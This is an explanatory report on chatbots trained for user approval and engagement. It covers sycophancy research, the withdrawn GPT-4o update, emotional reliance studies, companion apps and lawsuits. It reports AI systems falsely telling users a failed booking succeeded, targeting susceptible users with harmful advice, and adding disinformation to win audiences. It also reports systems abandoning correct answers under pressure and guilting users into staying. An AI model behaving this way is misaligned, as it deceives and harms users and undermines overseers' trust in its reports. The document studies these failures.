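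*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is more ambitious, presenting a language model as a general model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism that produces it. A model like this could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including non-human data, so its success is weak evidence of how people think.

This objection matters even to a company that only wants accurate forecasts, because companies use simulators mainly to predict reactions to things that users have not yet seen. If a model has only learned patterns from an old feed, its accuracy on that feed is a poor guide to its accuracy on a feed that changes those patterns. Knowing why users react as they do would help the company judge which patterns are likely to last.

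### Training a model to please a simulated audience

Researchers can also use a simulated audience to train the model that writes the messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would beat a competitor's.

For the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article. Twenty simulated readers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different personal description, commented on the posts and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning post. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, which showed what they had liked or disliked. Nothing in the training rewarded false statements, and the instructions told the models to be truthful.

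After training, El and Zou compared each model with its original version on 1,024 new articles. They used GPT-4o to look for harmful content and had people check its accuracy. These are the results for the second version of the method:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won against the original model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before training | 1.66% | 7.78% |
| Posts with disinformation, after training | 4.79% | 5.53% |
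| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, before training | 1.60% | 0.98% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, after training | 1.86% | 1.37% |

The paper's best-known result, for Qwen, is that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure is how far Qwen's share of comparisons won exceeded the 50% expected for equally good models. Assuming Qwen wrote one post per article, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose by only about three, too few to mean much.

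Llama also became more popular with the simulated readers, but it produced less disinformation. Models can therefore win over this audience without making more false claims, and the results do not show that falsehoods caused the gains in popularity. Across all three tasks, harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because for sales and elections it pairs one trained model's increase in success with another's increase in harm.

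Some of the disinformation was minor. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Still, a small error is worrying if the model learned to make it because specific or dramatic details attract readers.

The simulated readers did not see the articles, so they could not check the numbers in the posts. Real readers usually don't check either, but a few might correct a mistake in public, and others might stop trusting the account. In the simulation, each comparison was separate, and a writer had no reputation to lose. The readers were also all simulated by the same language model, GPT-4o mini. If they were as similar to each other as the simulated users in OmniBehavior, twenty of them provided much less information than twenty people would, and the trained models may partly have learned what GPT-4o mini likes,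 which is only a proxy for what real readers like.

El and Zou did check one result with people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one by the original version of Llama and one by the trained version. Participants said the trained version's pitch would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. This shows that training on a simulated audience can make messages more persuasive to real people. But participants only said what they would buy, and El and Zou ran no such test for social media posts or election messages, where the increases in disinformation were larger.

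The experiment is in effect a fast, automated version of how publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking formula. A company with a simulated audience could learn which posts a formula ranks highly before publishing anything, and repeat the test whenever the formula changed.

### Simulated platforms

Some researchers let simulated users interact on an artificial platform, where each response becomes part of the situation that other users respond to. Mistakes can therefore accumulate, and a slight tendency to like everything could change who becomes popular. In OmniBehavior, one mistake does not affect the next because every prediction starts from a real history.

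Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a simulated social media platform with language models as users and no ranking algorithm, and the users still formed polarised networks. If real people behave the same way, switching off engagement ranking would not be enough to prevent such networks. It is plausible that they do, since X's users mostly follow accounts that share their values.

The simulation shows that polarised networks can form without a ranking algorithm among users who behave like the simulated ones, but not that they form this way among people. Park and colleagues found that language models tend to exaggerate how closely attitudes follow ideology, so simulated partisans may separate more readily than real ones. Their excessive activity could add to this effect by giving them more opportunities to choose a side, while their politeness might make their disagreements milder. Researchers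 cannot correct the result by subtracting a known error, because these biases have different effects and their sizes depend on the model and on how much it knows about each person.

Comparing two ranking algorithms in a simulation does not necessarily cancel out the simulated users' biases, even though the same biases affect both sides. Qiang describes an earlier simulation by Törnberg and others in which a "bridging" algorithm, designed to connect people across political divides, encouraged constructive discussion between opponents. Unusually polite simulated users would find such discussion easier than real users would.

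In a review cited by Schwager and colleagues, Larooij and Törnberg call validation the central challenge for simulations that use language models in place of users. Many studies only check whether the simulated conversations look plausible, or whether overall statistics resemble those of real platforms. A stricter test would be to create simulated users from the records of real accounts up to a certain date, let them interact, and compare the connections they form with those the real accounts went on to form. If the simulated network divided along party lines much more sharply than the real one, the language model would probably be responsible for part of the simulated polarisation.

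## Chatbots trained on user approval

El and Zou trained language models to please simulated readers. Companies also train chatbots to please their users, partly by collecting real people's judgements. This usually makes a chatbot more useful, because people tend to prefer correct, clear answers. It can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

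### How approval becomes behaviour

In the standard method, approval shapes a chatbot in three steps:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, and people mark which of two answers they prefer.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

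The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job and open a café. In answer A, the chatbot explains that their savings would run out in four months. In answer B, it calls the plan brave and inspiring. If 60 out of 100 people prefer B, the formula gives B a score 0.41 higher than A's. The reward model's prediction is correct, since most people do prefer B. But its score, like an engagement score, doesn't reflect why they prefer B.

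The third step can turn people's mild preference for an answer into a strong tendency for the chatbot to give it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the chatbot far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of answer B over answer A by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With the same preferences, a chatbot that originally chose B 5% of the time will choose it about 7% of the time when β is 1, but about 75% of the time when β is 0.1.

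Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Another kind of signal comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate single answers to their own questions. Users care more about the answers than paid raters do, and are also more likely to enjoy being praised.

### What chatbots and feeds have in common

A feed's ranking score and a reward model both turn people's reactions into a number for a system to maximise. But a feed can only show posts that someone has already written, whereas a chatbot can write praise for the café plan on request and adapt it to the user.

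Mistakes are also harder to undo in a chatbot than in a feed. X can reorder the next feed by changing a weight in a configuration file. A reward model shapes a chatbot's behaviour during training, so to correct a mistake the developer has to retrain the chatbot, return to an older version or give it new standing instructions.

Developers train chatbots on several goals besides user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's published rules for its models, along with whether users like the answer. Some of these goals can reduce flattery, particularly where a developer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Personal advice rarely has an answer to check, so approval probably has more influence there.

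A chatbot can be trained on user approval without being trained on time spent, since a person can rate an answer highly and then close the app. Usage may still affect which version a company releases. OpenAI, for example, tests new versions on a small number of users and looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. A company that repeatedly released the most-used version would favour heavier use even if training never rewarded it.

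### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

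The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores the accurate answer about the café 0.3 points higher than the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the developer adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher overall.

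Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the decision. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

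The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts such ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

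In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training and instructions, and let more users test models before release. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, because a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. In the second account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an optional early trial phase, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

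These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI's tests missed the problem, since the company had little to gain by admitting this. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements, and did not say how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes. Some of the promised remedies still depend on user approval. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a reaction to one answer, but a person who never learns that the café plan was bad may stay satisfied for a long time. Letting users choose a personality could also lead the people who least need flattery to pick the most flattering one.

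### Where in training sycophancy appears

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback well before the GPT-4o update. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, found that language models repeated users' stated views, and did so more after training on human feedback. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The models tested are now obsolete, but many later papers cite these studies as evidence that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

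Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Between the base model and the finished one come instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and preference training, which uses comparisons. Averaged over the three models, the rates of sycophancy were:

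| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Instruction tuning accounted for most of the rise in validation and much of the rise in agreement with users' opinions. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest increase in agreement came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify and uses no human approval.

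Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that was associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Examples from the two stages activated it about equally in two of the three models, but instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the other stage. The datasets that activated it most strongly were all from instruction tuning, and many described people in a positive tone.

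These results are a good reason not to blame preference training for all sycophancy, but they don't rule out approval as a cause. Stronger chatbots that had been through preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples, so the small models may have learned from them to agree with users. In all three models, the preferred answers also activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did, on average. All three developers trained directly on comparisons, whereas OpenAI described reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The GPT-4o update may therefore have added sycophancy to a model that already had a lot of it.

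### Training on users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot had new conversations with these simulated users and was then trained on their ratings.

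At first, bad behaviour could win approval from every simulated user. Some users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Because these users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions. These habits developed within a few rounds of training, in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so learning them did not require planning far ahead.

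The team then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from descriptions of their character and earlier conversations, and gave harmful advice almost only to them. In one example, two users had nearly identical stories, but only the one described as easily convinced received encouragement. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

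Ordinary tests can miss this. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to all of the susceptible 2% and to nobody else, a test on randomly chosen users will show an increase of only two percentage points. A test that leaves out the cues the chatbot uses to identify those users may show no increase. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on this chatbot, its scores were no worse than before the training.

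The researchers tried to prevent the harm in two ways. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

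This experiment shows that a chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to identify susceptible users, if such users exist and show recognisable signs. It does not measure how many real users would give a thumbs-up to encouragement of drug use, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. They consider it plausible that at least a small minority would. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually, because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

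### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy to include affirming a person's actions as well as agreeing with their claims. The study tested 11 chatbot models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

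The researchers then tested the effects of such answers on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic answers changed participants' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the disapproving ones.

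| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People who received sycophantic advice were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

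Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it objective or fair when it had only echoed their view. A developer that trained on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to make amends.

The comparison group received disapproval rather than a neutral answer, so some of the measured effect may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral answer because readers often took neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them a lower willingness to apologise need not be harmful. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outside judges had already found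 the person in the wrong. The experiments measured participants' intentions after one conversation, not what they later did about their conflicts or whether they came to depend on the chatbot.

### Sycophancy in models released in 2026

Companies now test for sycophancy, but their figures are hard to interpret. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's own automated audit, which checked roughly 4,000 test conversations per model for excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user had not asked for. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. This suggests that open flattery is now uncommon in these models, at least in the situations Anthropic tests. But a low average could hide serious failures with a few users, and the audit does not measure how well a model resists a user who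 keeps arguing.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this resistance in *SPINE*. They had a language model play a user who is mistaken, never gives in and makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Another 100 began with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A tested model failed if it stated the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth.

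| Model | False claim, failed within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 cases per model in which the model never gave the correct answer at the start, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy. Most of the other failures don't seem to come from ignorance. For the models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called agreement a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. This evidence is suggestive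 rather than conclusive, because written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how a model produces an answer.

The failure rates do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because few people argue with a chatbot about traffic lights for 25 turns. The simulated user also adapted its arguments to each reply, and models failed much less often against arguments written in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. The rise between 5 and 25 turns still matters, because a short test would make all these models look more reliable than they are with a stubborn user. Models most often weakened their position after emotional appeals, which people asking for personal advice are likely to make without meaning to test the model.

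### Support and sycophancy

People often want warmth and agreement from a chatbot, and sometimes they are right to want them. Someone whose father has just died does not need a list of the mistakes they made while caring for him. A user who says the chatbot has made an error may be right, and then the chatbot should correct itself. If a developer penalised all agreement, the chatbot would contradict people even when they were right, and it would be no more accurate than one that flattered them. Users' approval is also informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

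This argument justifies a kind tone better than it justifies false reassurance. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, whereas endorsing their behaviour affected both. A chatbot can therefore be friendly without misleading people about a conflict. Developers may still find it hard to train a chatbot to be warm without making it more sycophantic. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

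A tester can distinguish support from sycophancy by changing what the user hopes to hear while keeping the facts the same. The chatbot's judgement should stay the same even if its tone changes. For example, the tester could submit the café plan first as the user's own dream, and then as a rival's plan that the user hopes will fail. A supportive chatbot might be gentler with the first user, but it would tell both that the money runs out in four months.

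Yang and colleagues describe a test of this kind for personal conflicts. It uses 1,591 pairs of posts, with each pair describing the same dispute from both sides. A chatbot that tells both people they were not in the wrong counts as sycophantic. It can comfort both of them and still pass if it is consistent about who was at fault. The test is less reliable if the two versions contain different facts, or if neither person did anything wrong.

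For questions with a known answer, testers can compare how often a chatbot changes its answer when the user's objection is right and when it is wrong. The chatbot is responding to pressure if it changes its answer equally often in both cases, and learning from the user if it does so mainly when the objection is right, even if it apologises warmly each time.

Some facts about a user should change a chatbot's advice. For example, it should answer a question about drinking differently if the user is recovering from alcoholism. A tester therefore has to vary the user's hopes without varying their needs. People may also knowingly ask only for encouragement, perhaps on the night before an exam when it is too late to study, and giving it to them misleads nobody. But the person with the café plan asked whether to leave their job, and praise does not answer that question, even if the user gives it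 a thumbs-up.

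## Emotional reliance on chatbots and the incentive to prolong use

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other support or is hard to give up. Someone who asks a chatbot for encouragement the night before an exam may return the next night for company.

Emotional reliance differs from both frequent use and attachment. A programmer may consult a chatbot forty times a day and never think of it at weekends, while someone who relies on one may talk to it for only twenty minutes every evening, but do so instead of ringing their sister. A person can also be fond of a chatbot character and still have friends to turn to. Attachment and reliance overlap when the character disappears. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Laestadius and colleagues on the companion app Replika, whose users described intense loss when the company abruptly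 changed or ended their relationship with the chatbot.

A dangerous reply to a suicidal person can do damage in one conversation, even if that person rarely uses a chatbot. Lawsuits often allege this kind of harm together with emotional reliance, but a company could prevent one without preventing the other.

Reliance can begin with useful help. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) asked a "Psychologist" character about a girl he liked, and after several conversations he depended on it for guidance. Another felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. In that case, the lack of other support may have caused the reliance rather than resulted from it.

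### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen users with those who were among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

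Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users showed most signs of emotional use in almost none of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the team's survey, which received 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

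The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. 981 people finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

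| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

The coefficients mean that people who used the chatbot for longer tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. But when the team first measured dependence and problematic use, after a week, both were close to the bottom of their scales.

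Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

At the same amount of daily use, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with longer use. With long daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less human contact and more problematic use than text, but the engaging voice was not. Making a chatbot sound warmer therefore does not necessarily make people rely on it more.

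The engaging voice kept people talking longer, for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. This complicates comparisons at the same amount of use. Six minutes a day is about average for the engaging voice, but someone who types to a chatbot for that long is unusually keen. Comparing these different kinds of people may make the voice look better than it is.

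### Why heavy use does not prove the cause

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both.

Suppose ten participants go through a break-up in the second week. Their loneliness would have risen by 0.7 points without a chatbot, but talking to ChatGPT for fifteen minutes a day limits the rise to 0.5. Everyone else talks to it for five minutes a day and feels the same as before. The heavy users finish lonelier than the rest, although the chatbot helped them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct this, because the break-ups happened later. The data could look the same if the chatbot had made the heavy users lonelier by taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends.

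Comparing users who chose voice with users who chose text can mislead about the effect of voice. In an early sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. A plausible explanation is that people who want an intimate conversation tend to choose voice.

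Many participants also dropped out of the trial, which had recruited 2,539 people. Those who finished used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for about 28. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to a court filing described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The trial therefore provides little evidence about use on that scale. Researchers could test the effects of such heavy use by paying a random group of heavy users to cut down, as economists have done with Facebook users.

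### Relief and dependence in companion apps

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

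This is good evidence that companion chatbots do not quickly harm the average person or make them dependent. But a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it could easily miss serious harm to one participant in fifty. People told to chat for a study may also differ from those who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

Other experiments, described in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), found that talking to a companion chatbot can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when people feel heard. Structured mental health programmes that use chatbots can also reduce anxiety and improve well-being, with larger gains among people who are lonelier or have less support. But the paper also describes research on longer use, in which people who turned to companions because they were lonely sometimes drifted further from friends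 and family.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) supports the more worrying account, reporting that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. This finding is open to the same doubt as the results for heavy users, because people's friendships may already have been fading when they began to use a companion more.

A chatbot can relieve loneliness and create dependence in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. A company that measured only satisfaction or loneliness would count these users as successes.

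### What OpenAI measures

In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people finished what they had come to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned each day, week or month. A chatbot that comforts someone for ten minutes every night can do poorly on time spent but very well on daily returns.

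Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that how often users returned to ChatGPT had influenced OpenAI's decisions. They wrote that the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew for flattery had done well in a test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

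This reporting is evidence that OpenAI pursues return visits, but it does not show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT with a reward for them. A company can attract more daily users without encouraging reliance, for example with better search or a lower price. But if it chooses between versions of a chatbot by how often users return, it could favour one that encourages reliance.

Advertising strengthens the financial motive to prolong use. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them with US adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers, and repeated that it did not optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT.

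A subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the chatbot, but the company pays for the computing power behind each conversation. Suppose a conversation costs one cent to run. A subscriber who has 300 extra conversations a month costs the company $3 and brings in no extra revenue, although they may be less likely to cancel. If advertising earns three cents per conversation, the same 300 conversations with a free user add $6 of profit. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI an incentive to prolong use that subscriptions mostly did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has acted on this incentive, because it has not published enough detail about the reward signals it uses in training or the measures it uses to choose between versions.

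Long use does not guarantee profit. Character.AI's users spent long periods on its app, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

### Companion apps that reward longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has published direct evidence of training for engagement. Irvine and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*:

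1. The company takes replies from past conversations and labels them by what the user did next, such as whether they carried on talking.
2. It trains a reward model to predict these labels for new replies.
3. At each turn, the chatbot writes several possible replies, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Each reply only has to make users slightly more likely to continue for conversations to lengthen this much. If users have a 90% chance of continuing after every reply, they receive 10 replies on average, and at 94% they receive almost 17.

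A reply that tells a better story and a reply that pleads with the user not to leave can earn the same score from this reward model. The paper is from 2023 and used a small model, so it does not establish how Chai or its competitors train chatbots now.

Companion chatbots sometimes plead with users not to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 replies to farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of them, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. One app never used such tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

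In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. This increase is large partly because most people stop soon after an ordinary farewell. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, which makes these replies an unusually clear case of engagement without value to the user. People who felt manipulated were also more inclined to stop using the app. The audit does not show whether any company intended this behaviour. A chatbot could have learned it from a reward for longer conversations, or from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay.

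### How many users are at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each group was about 1.2 million people.

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unconnected with a chatbot, and some of them tell it. The signs are also so rare that small detection errors could distort the estimates. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be mistakes. The system would also miss anyone who gave no explicit sign. The figures do show that even a very uncommon failure could affect thousands of people every week.

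### Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google

Plaintiffs have filed dozens of lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and gave him practical help. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times in nine months, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer says Adam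 used ChatGPT exactly as its makers had programmed it to work. The court has sealed the chat logs, so outsiders can't check the excerpts either side has chosen. A jury is due to hear the case, and in November 2026 Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed it among the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training can weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that first offers a helpline may later fail to protect the user (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025). This acknowledgement does not establish what caused Adam Raine's death. But it links prolonged use to harm in a crisis, because anything that lengthens conversations also brings more people to the point where the safeguards are weakest.

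Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Other suits concern delusions rather than reliance. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let this suit continue alongside a separate one on behalf of the mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether the claims in either suit are true.

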